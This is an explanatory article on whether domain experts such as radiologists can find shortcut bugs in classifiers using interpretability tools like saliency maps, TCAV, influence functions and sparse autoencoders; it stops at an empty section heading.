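# Can domain experts find bugs in classifiers with interpretability tools?

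## What counts as a bug in a classifier, and why ask a domain expert to find it?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as an image or a text, to one of several classes. Developers usually judge it on a test set, which consists of labelled examples they kept out of training. A classifier can score well on the test set and still rely on the wrong evidence. Interpretability tools, which show people what drives a model's predictions, might help catch this fault. One proposal is to have people who know the subject matter, such as physicians, use these tools to look for it.

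A much-cited case comes from chest X-rays. In pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows on every X-ray until someone removes it. Many hospital X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube. A classifier that learns to detect tubes will get many of those labels right without learning much about lungs.

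*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) documented the problem in a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained. The network's AUC (the probability that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network therefore did worse on the patients who more urgently need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas someone with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated.

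### Why the test score does not reveal it

The test films came from the same collection as the training films, and 80% of the pneumothoraces among them had a drain, so relying on the drain improves the model's score in testing just as it did in training. Suppose a hypothetical test set has 100 collapsed lungs, 80 of them with drains, and the model catches 76 of the 80 but only 8 of the other 20. It has caught 84% overall, which looks respectable, but it has missed 60% of the patients without drains, who most need the diagnosis.

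The usual remedy for this kind of averaging is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, here the 40% for undrained lungs. But nobody can compute it until someone has thought of the subgroup and labelled it. ChestX-ray14 came with labels for 14 diseases but none for drains.

A cue like the drain is a shortcut, or spurious correlation. It is correlated with the label in the training data and the model relies on it, but it is not evidence for the label. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists others, including pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and the patient's position in X-rays used to detect COVID-19.

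### Where bugs come from

Shortcuts are one kind of model bug. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as contamination in training or prediction that makes the model give wrong answers or learn associations that cause errors. By this definition, the drain classifier has a bug even when all its answers are correct, and a single wrong answer on a blurry film isn't necessarily a bug. Some researchers reserve the word for programming mistakes, and others for test errors that are especially damaging or hard to explain.

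Adebayo and colleagues sort bugs by whether the contamination is in the training data, the model's parameters or a new input given to the trained model. Training searches for parameters θ that make a loss L(X, Y; θ) small, where X is the training inputs and Y is their labels. The trained model f then computes a prediction f(x; θ) for a new input x.

| Source | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
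| Training data | X or Y | Every bird in the training photographs appears against blue sky, so the model associates sky with birds |
| Model | θ | A coding mistake resets some of the trained weights to their starting values |
| Test input | x | The images that the model meets in use come from a different source, or went through different preprocessing |

The drain and wrong labels both belong in the first row. A physician has an obvious advantage there, and perhaps in the last row, since both rows concern what the data depict. It is hard to see how medical training would help with the reset weights.

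Adebayo and colleagues also built such faults on purpose. For the first kind they pasted all their birds onto sky and all their dogs onto bamboo forest. The resulting model then classified backgrounds with no animal in them at 97% accuracy, so it had certainly learned the background. This is a planted bug: because the researchers put it there, they know the right answer and can score anyone who goes looking for it. They can also count false alarms, which are reports of bugs that the model does not have. (In their own experiment, 54 people judging such models went mainly by the predictions and made little use of the explanations.)

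### The debugging loop

Finding a bug and doing something about it takes roughly five steps.

1. Inspect the model. The radiologist in the drain case inspected errors. An explanation gives the inspector more to go on. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, often drawn over the image as a heat map (also called a saliency map). Other explanations work with concepts, properties that a person can name, such as "snow" or "chest drain", each tied to a direction or a unit inside the model.
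2. Form a hypothesis that could turn out false, for instance that a visible drain raises the model's pneumothorax score. How specific to be is a real difficulty. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), one participant could not decide between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". Another dealt with the same uncertainty by starting broad and narrowing the hypothesis when tests did not bear it out.
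3. Test it by changing the suspected cue and nothing else. This is a concept intervention: the tester turns one concept up or down, either inside the model or in the input, and observes how the prediction changes. Erasing the tube from a film should lower the score if the hypothesis is right.
4. Confirm it on many cases, because one film can mislead.
5. Repair the model, or restrict its use, and measure again.

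The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common source of concepts for the first and third steps. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) apply one to a classifier that sorts news articles by topic and represents each token (a word or part of a word) internally as 768 numbers. The SAE is a second network, trained to reproduce those numbers through 6,144 hidden units, of which only eight may be active at a time. Ideally, this constraint leads each unit to represent a single concept. One unit responds to sports statistics, for example, but some participants who tried the tool complained of units they could not interpret.

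*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) describes a formal debugging loop for ordinary software, in which the developer logs a hypothesis, a prediction, an experiment, an observation and a conclusion. Work on correcting models through explanations has often been less strict. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies on models that process language, most of them simple text classifiers, and describes a three-step workflow: show people explanations, collect their feedback, and update the model. The workflow has no separate step for checking whether the person's diagnosis is right before it is used to update the model. The survey warns that a series of local fixes can leave the model worse overall. It counts work as debugging only if it fixes the bug, whereas for other researchers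 finding the bug is enough. Finding and fixing are worth separating because a person may be good at one and poor at the other.

Even in the drain case, skipping the third step leaves the conclusion uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues went from a hunch to a comparison of subgroups, and a gap between subgroups does not prove that the model uses the tube. They note that the films with drains had better labels, and undrained lungs might simply be harder to read. Newer evidence is stronger. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard network on films from CheXpert, another public collection, selected so that three quarters of the diseased cases had a drain. The AUC was 0.995 on test films where the diseased patients had drains and the healthy ones did not, but 0.23 where this pattern was reversed. That is far below the 0.5 expected from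 guessing, because the network mostly ranked healthy people with a tube as more likely to be diseased than sick people without one. Poor labels or difficult films would normally push the AUC towards 0.5, not far below it. Classifiers built on large pre-trained image models did better, but the shortcut affected them too.

The signal can be faint outside such deliberately skewed data. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built on MedCLIP, a medical model pre-trained on images and text, and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also inspected five films by eye and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain". Such labelling errors make it hard to tell how large the true gap is.

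### What each kind of person can contribute

The loop involves two questions. The first is whether a cue is legitimate evidence for the label, and the second is whether the model uses that cue. A domain expert, someone trained in the classifier's subject, can answer the first without knowing any machine learning. A practitioner, someone who builds or studies models, has the skills to answer the second.

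It is harder to say what counts as a bug than the drain example suggests. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a classifier that sorts X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal. Implanted metal hardware is one of the things that make an X-ray abnormal in that dataset, so a model that responds to the metal is working as intended. The same kind of man-made object can be a proper finding in one task and a shortcut in another, and one can't tell which from the pixels alone. One has to know what the label means and how the object got there.

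*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) shows the division of labour in practice, with an AI coding agent as the practitioner. A clinician named chest drains as a likely shortcut and asked for a pneumothorax model that depended on them less. The training X-rays had no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a separate drain detector. The clinician agreed, and the agent used the detector's output both to measure the dependence and to reduce it. The partial correlation between the model's pneumothorax predictions and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and the AUC on drain-free X-rays rose in all the test cohorts. The clinician's one piece of knowledge was evidently very useful, but it came from clinical practice, not from inspecting a model, and the drain problem had been in the literature for years. We therefore learn little from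 this example about whether an expert can discover a shortcut that nobody has described.

That may well be harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that reviewing errors works only if the reviewer can recognise the pattern by eye, and that reviewers may miss rare subgroups. Zhao and colleagues concede that even experienced clinicians can miss traces of how a hospital acquires its images. A radiologist has a word for a tube, but may have none for faint noise from a particular scanner, spread over the whole film.

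Researchers also often recruit lay participants, who have no training in either the subject or machine learning, because they are easy to find. Other research uses automated auditors, which are programs that propose and test hypotheses about a model without human involvement. These programs are now usually agents built on language models.

### Explanatory debugging

The idea that the people who use a model should debug it goes back at least to Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*. They argued that when a program learns from one user's own data, its designer cannot fix every copy, and only that user can say whether its output is correct. They proposed that the system explain its predictions and the user explain back where the reasoning went wrong. In an early study of 74 people with no experience of machine learning, only one of four versions of the tool led to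 significantly better classifiers. With the other three, many of the participants' corrections did more harm than good.

A second study, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), tested a more developed system. It gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. None had taken more than an introductory programming course. The classifier began with ten labelled messages. Forty participants saw which words it used and how much each counted, and could add, remove or reweight words. The other 37 could only label more messages.

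The researchers then tested how well people understood the classifier by asking why it would put each of twelve new messages in one folder or the other. The group with explanations averaged 15.8 points out of 24, and the group without them averaged 10.4. The first group's classifiers were also better, with an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false positives) of 0.85 against 0.77. However, these classifiers used only a short list of words. When the researchers recomputed the scores with every word in the labelled messages, the group with explanations scored 0.87 and the group without them scored 0.94. Each action improved the classifier more for people with explanations, but people without them had spent their time labelling and scored higher because they had labelled about four times as many messages.

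*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) credits explanatory debugging as the first framework to build explanations into the interactive training of models. The 2015 study is limited as evidence on finding bugs. Its classifier was simple enough for the explanation to show the actual calculation, unlike a neural network that reads X-rays. No one had hidden a fault in the classifier, and the participants were teaching an undertrained model a distinction that most people already know.

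### Who the "experts" usually are

Much of the later research has a similar gap between the people it tested and the people it is meant to help. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128 that tested an explanation on people. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some. Many of the 128 recruited college students, and some had only two or three domain experts. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, seven used participants the researchers selected, three used crowdworkers, four used a simulation instead of people, and one did not report who took part.

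The word "expert" in a paper doesn't always mean a domain expert either. Kerrigan and colleagues ran what they call an expert pilot evaluation of their news-classifier tool with five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability. They are a sensible group for learning whether practitioners can use the tool, but they are not domain experts. In medicine, by contrast, participants may have domain knowledge without understanding machine learning. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts medical students and residents among participants with formal medical knowledge, and only 9 of its 116 participant groups were known to understand both medicine and machine learning.

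Readers often cannot tell what a study's participants knew about the domain. Of the 121 studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), 57 reported this, and 35 of those involved domain experts. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) ask researchers to separately report participants' expertise in the domain, AI and data analysis, since a person can have any one of these without the others.

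## What do explanations show an expert about a model?

A neural network that reads X-rays contains millions of numbers, and a radiologist cannot tell from them whether its predictions depend on chest drains. Explanation methods convert some of these numbers into a form a person can judge. An expert might get a heat map over the X-ray, a score for a concept such as "drain", a list of the training X-rays that most affected a prediction, or a list of patterns the network represents internally. These explanations give different kinds of information, which are easy to confuse.

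### Feature attribution

The simplest heat map comes from a gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model with the score S(I) = w·I + b, where I lists the pixel values of an image. Each pixel's weight shows how much that pixel counts toward the score. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and each pixel's weight is then the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. One backward pass computes all the derivatives. The map shows their absolute values, so a small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

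A pixel can strongly affect a model's output and still have a derivative of zero. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so x gets no credit, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a tube conspicuous enough to push the pneumothorax score to its maximum could leave the map dark.

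Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, usually a black image. It averages each pixel's derivative along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the toy example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the attribution to x is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). But with a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero however the model uses it. Air looks nearly black on a chest X-ray, and radiologists look for escaped air to diagnose a collapsed lung, so a black baseline would be a bad choice for this task.

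Pixel maps also tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a coarser alternative, Grad-CAM, which uses the feature maps of a late layer. Each feature map is a grid of numbers that records where the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive values. The result is a smooth blob that may cover both a tube and the lung behind it.

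LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a prediction using only the model's inputs and outputs. It divides the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with random parts missing (greyed out, in images) and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting how many parts the linear model can use. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

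The best-known example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is a classifier that separates newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is close to the most favourable case for an explanation, because each cue is a single word that anyone can see has nothing to do with religion.

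LIME can assign importance only to the parts of an input that it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image. Noise from a particular scanner would pose the same problem. Each explanation also holds only near one input, and a second run may give different coefficients because it uses a different random set of altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

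All heat maps leave the expert to work out what about the bright region matters. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, object that users have to go through the maps one picture at a time and cannot choose which concept to ask about. In their experiment, 50 crowdworkers used such maps to judge which of two cues mattered more, and they were right only 52% of the time. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that when a map looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

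### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that lets the user directly test a model's sensitivity to a concept. To test a pneumothorax classifier's sensitivity to drains, the user would take the following steps.

1. Collect films that show a drain and a second set of random films. The examples can be few: 30 pictures per concept were enough in one of their tests.
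2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer, which form a vector f(x) for each film x.
3. Fit a linear boundary that separates the two sets of vectors. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the drain films.
4. For each film labelled "pneumothorax", compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v, where h is the rest of the network, from this layer to the class score. S(x) is positive if a small step towards "drain" would raise the pneumothorax score.
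5. Count the share of these films for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has only two units and step 3 gave v = (0.8, 0.6) for drains. Fitting the boundary again as a control, with arbitrary films in place of the drain films, might give (0.6, −0.8).

| Film | Gradient of the class score | S(x) for "drain" | S(x) for the random concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.10 | 0.20 |
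| B | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| C | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.52 | −0.36 |
| D | (−0.6, 0.3) | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| E | (0.9, −0.4) | 0.48 | 0.86 |

The TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8 for drains and 3/5 = 0.6 for a meaningless concept. A linear boundary can usually separate any two small sets of images, so a single score is weak evidence. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with fresh random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Suppose five repetitions give 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 for drains, and 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 for random concepts. The averages are 0.80 and 0.52. The first is clearly different from 0.5 (t = 4.7, p ≈ 0.01) and the second is not (t = 0.2), even though one random run reached 0.8. In their experiments, the test rejected the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer.

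The score counts only signs. Film B, where the drain hardly matters, contributes as much as film A, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score 1.0.

There is some evidence that TCAV scores track what a network uses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained four networks on photographs with captions printed on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. They tested the networks on photographs without captions, which showed how much each had relied on the captions. The TCAV scores agreed closely with these results.

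They also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The model often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). The TCAV score at level 1 was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2, and a doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give it less weight. This is close to what advocates of expert debugging have in mind, but it is one doctor's comment on one result, and the overgrading was already visible in the model's errors.

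TCAV is poorly suited to discovering shortcuts because somebody has to think of the concept first. The examples also define the concept more than its name does. When Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of what the CEOs in the examples wore. A "drain" vector could similarly pick up the monitoring wires and lying position of patients ill enough to have a drain.

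### Ranking the training examples

Another approach is to find which training examples produced a prediction. The direct test is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the predictions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually infeasible because it requires training a new model for every example. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) instead use influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, to estimate the effect of removing an example.

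In the version that *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies to text classifiers, the score of training example i for one particular prediction is, before rescaling,

score(i) = g·H⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the model's parameters, g is the gradient of the loss for this prediction, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Roughly, the score is high if learning from example i shifts the parameters in a direction that favours this prediction. Without the example, the model would be less confident if the score is positive and more confident if it is negative.

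Ranking training images by their influence on a prediction can reveal a feature that is absent from the test image, which a heat map of that image cannot show. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers added a patch to training images of sheep and then examined the model's prediction for a test image without the patch. When they ranked the training images with a simpler gradient-similarity score, the most influential were those with both a sheep and the patch. Similarly, when the classifier misses an undrained pneumothorax, the film contains no tube for a heat map to highlight, but the ranking might bring up films with tubes.

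The expert still has to notice what the top-ranked films have in common, and the ranking itself may be inaccurate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines newer methods that follow the training run step by step, and finds that errors arise when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the real one. Matching the formula to the actual optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) improved the estimates' correlation with true influence by 10% to more than 300% in four settings.

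Such rankings are better established as a way to find bad data. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, 2025) reports that an example's influence on its own prediction is an effective sign of a wrong label, but that none of the existing signals detects anomalous examples. An X-ray of a collapsed lung with a drain has the right label and looks like most of the others in its class, so there is little reason to expect such a check to flag it.

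### Features from a sparse autoencoder

With a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to name the concepts in advance. Researchers call each of its hidden units a feature. The SAE approximates an activation vector x of the original network as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The direction dᵢ and the vector b are the same for every input, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input. Almost all the strengths are zero, so for one X-ray the sum might reduce to x ≈ b + 3.0·d(tube) + 1.2·d(rib) + 0.4·d(side marker). A person, or more often a language model, names each feature afterward, based on what the inputs that activate it most strongly appear to share.

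If the class score is a linear function of this layer, w·x + c, each feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to it. With an activation of 3.0, the tube feature would add 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the score if w·d(tube) were 0.5, but nothing if w·d(tube) were 0. This calculation doesn't work at earlier layers, because the score is not a linear function of them.

The method can turn up cues that few people would think to test. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on classifiers that distinguish human peer reviews of scientific papers from AI-written ones. The classifiers were almost perfect, which made the researchers suspect oddities in the data. One feature responded to double colons after bold section headers. It was active in 11 human reviews and in more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. People could disagree about whether this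 is a shortcut. Dugan and colleagues point out that a formatting habit could be fair evidence if AI systems show it in every context.

### How SAEfarer decides which features to show

An SAE can also have too many features for an expert to read. The one for Kerrigan and colleagues' news classifier has 6,144, so their tool, SAEfarer, ranks them using confusion matrices, which count how many inputs fall into each combination of true and predicted class. SAEfarer builds a matrix for each feature from only the articles in which at least one token activates it. The user picks a true class and a predicted class, and the tool sorts the features by the percentage of their articles with that combination.

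Suppose a user wants to know why the model files science and technology articles under business. The figures here are invented.

| Feature | Articles that activate it | Science/technology articles misfiled as business | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers of chip makers | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Lawsuits against software firms | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Share prices | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

The top feature's rank is based on four articles, while the bottom feature is active in far more of the errors. SAEfarer also shows how often each feature is active, so an attentive user can allow for this. But the ranking ignores how strongly a feature is active, and Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are noisier.

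The user can also choose "any" class or "different" (every class except the one selected), for example to rank features by how often the model is wrong about any class. The choice of ranking would matter for a shortcut like the drain, because a tube feature would not activate on the undrained lungs that the model tends to miss. A user who ranked features by missed cases might therefore never see it. Ranking by "predicted pneumothorax, any true label" would be more likely to show the feature, but it would also show many features for legitimate signs of the disease, and a radiologist would have to recognise that the tube is not one of those signs.

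Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with the five PhD students in interpretability mentioned earlier. Each joined a two-hour video call that included a tutorial and some practice, then spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier. The instructions were open-ended, with suggestions such as looking for features that go with mistakes or seem surprising. An interview followed, and the students rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as "good". The pilot showed that people with this background can operate the tool and mostly like it, which was what the researchers wanted to learn. It did not test whether the tool helps anyone debug a classifier, because the researchers planted no bug and did not measure how many real bugs the students found.

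### When a concept's name misleads

A feature called "chest drain" can be active when there is no drain or inactive when there is one, but an expert who sees the name will naturally assume that neither happens.

Some features mix concepts. Kerrigan and colleagues show one whose strongest activations all concern the Space Shuttle, but whose weaker activations include the verb "shuttled" and the name USS Enterprise. A person who names the feature from its top examples would miss these other uses.

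Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, studied how common such problems are by building a tool for checking the explanations that language models write for SAE features. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b, a general-purpose language model, into five categories.

| Category | Source of the fault | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | None | The explanations match the examples |
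| Noisy activation | SAE | The examples have no pattern in common |
| Incoherent splitting | SAE | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary line |
| Missed syntax | Explanation | It omits a shared surface form, such as part of a word |
| Missed context | Explanation | It omits a shared topic, domain or tone |

The three researchers classed 45% to 51% of the features as well-explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. These totals are rough because each researcher gave a final category by hand to only about a hundred features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The team checked both sets of labels against a reference set that one of them had built with help from a language model. The manual labels had an average F1 score across the categories of 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1, and the extended labels only 0.23 to 0.29. Still, all three researchers found noise to be the most common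 fault by a wide margin. Automatic quality scores missed most of this noise, since a baseline that used only these scores classed 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well-explained.

Incoherent splitting is hard to catch. In one case, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's explanation looked accurate, and the gap was visible only when a researcher compared the two. If a network split "chest drain" in this way, an expert who examined only one of the two features would underestimate how much the model depends on drains.

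The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. One of the three researchers read the machine-written explanations before the example texts and later had to reverse three judgements. The other two formed their own view first and did not have this problem. Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend that tools make users form their own view before showing them the explanations. This seems sensible for physicians too, though three people is a very small sample.

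A feature with a good name may also fail to activate on many of the cases that the name covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call the share of these cases that activate the feature its sensitivity. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for texts that did activate it, so poor imitations do not explain the failures.

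That is only 6% of the interpretable features, so most did well. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that depend on longer context, which may have lower sensitivity. Larger SAEs, the natural choice for someone who wants finer concepts, also had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. An auditor who sorted films by a drain feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 would put half of the films with drains in the "no drain" group, which would make any difference between the groups harder to see.

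The third problem is missing context. SAEfarer shows the token that activates a feature and a few words on either side, but the students often asked for the whole article. Without it, they sometimes could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. Words outside the snippet can also affect the activation, so the feature may activate differently when a user pastes only the snippet into the tool's test box.

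Automatic checks can miss descriptions that are too broad. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the description "the word Tom" will get a perfect score even though it is too broad. When they informally tested a subset of their own descriptions, roughly half were too broad to some degree.

Most of this evidence concerns text. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on images, using 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. The SAEs reproduced the original activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of their variance. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe a feature from captions of image patches, then use the description to predict the feature's activity on other patches. The average correlation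 between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Part of the shortfall may come from the captions, which lose visual detail. Other common measures of interpretability did not correlate with this one or, for the most part, with each other in the expected way, so a practitioner cannot choose an SAE for a radiologist by its score alone.

Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a small survey, in which most participants correctly identified two features as "branches" and "water" but found it harder to predict where each would be active. An expert debugging a classifier needs to do both, because they can test a hypothesis about a feature only by predicting when the feature will respond.

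### A cue in the data may not be a cue the model uses

Even if a concept is named correctly, the model may not rely on it. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with shortcuts in text classifiers, formally distinguishes attributes that are correlated with a label from those the model relies on. An attribute a is correlated with a label y in the training data if P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). The model may rely on only some of the correlated attributes.

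Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not causation. A tube feature could be active on most of the films that a network classifies as pneumothorax because the network uses the tube. The same would happen if the network correctly based its classification on the lung and detected the tube without using it, because most of the patients with a collapsed lung have a tube. The feature's strength, f(tube), is the same in both cases, and only its effect on the score differs.

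Gradients and TCAV measure an effect on the score, but only for a tiny step, and TCAV's step is along a direction that may represent more than the drain. LIME makes larger changes, but it does so by giving the model films with grey patches. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that this kind of edit can lower the score simply because the result is unlike anything the network was trained on. A training film with a drain may rank high because of something else in the picture.

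A radiologist who sees a tube highlighted on a heat map, or a high TCAV score for drains, has a good hypothesis that the classifier relies on them. Confirming it still requires a concept intervention, such as turning down the corresponding SAE feature.

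## How can one tell whether a reported bug is real?

Suppose a radiologist reports that a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains. The report describes a genuine bug if three conditions hold:

1. The model relies on the drain.
2. The drain is not legitimate evidence for the label.
3. The reliance causes errors on inputs that matter.

The third condition makes this definition stricter than the one in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, under which a model can have a bug without making any mistakes. The condition is worth adding because someone has to decide whether to repair the model, restrict its use or leave it alone.

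### Reliance on the cue

*ExSum* (2022) points out that when people say a model relies on a watermark, they mean that it tends to do so on any image with the watermark. A single image on which the model relies on the watermark is therefore not enough to show that the bug is real.

A correlation in the data is not enough evidence of a bug either, because the classifier may not rely on it. *UNMASK* tests classifiers that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each suspicious pattern of words, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The tool then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, a classifier built on the language model BERT relied on nine, and one built on the related model RoBERTa relied on six. When the first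 sentence had a word like "always" and the second had one like "never", the odds of the associated label were ten times as high, yet neither classifier relied on this pattern.

Explanations can also point to cues that a model ignores. *ICON decomposition* (2026) inserted artificial marks, such as timestamps, into photographs of skin lesions at controlled rates. Concept activation vectors flagged marks that the classifiers had never learned to use.

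In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit for integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular attribution method. Both methods' attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. If a model has only one feature and gives the same output for the input and the baseline, the attribution must be zero, even if a slight change to the feature would change the output sharply. For models as flexible as neural networks, no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing whether the model is sensitive to a feature. This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also observed failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend testing sensitivity directly by running the model many times with different values of the feature.

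A practitioner or a program can do most of this checking without medical knowledge, but an expert has to confirm that an altered X-ray still shows the same disease. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical multiple-choice questions with images, calls a shortcut "expert-validated" only if an expert judges that the edited question is still medically valid and that the edit reduces the shortcut.

### Legitimacy of the cue

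The second condition is for domain experts to judge, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) agree in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. For example, a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. Even within a task, the same cue can be clinically valid in one question and a shortcut in another, so *MedQA-MM* treats automatic detections only as candidates.

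*UNMASK* tested a film-review classifier on 13 words that correlate strongly with the label "positive" or "negative", and found that it exploited none of them. *UNMASK* counts this as the correct result, since sentiment is what the task measures. But the tool's edits to the reviews were supposed to preserve the right answer, so they presumably replaced one word of praise with another, and a sound classifier would hardly react to that. The result also doesn't show that a program can do without an expert, because the tool drew on a language model's knowledge of what makes a review positive, and the equivalent knowledge for a chest X-ray is a radiologist's.

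### Errors that matter

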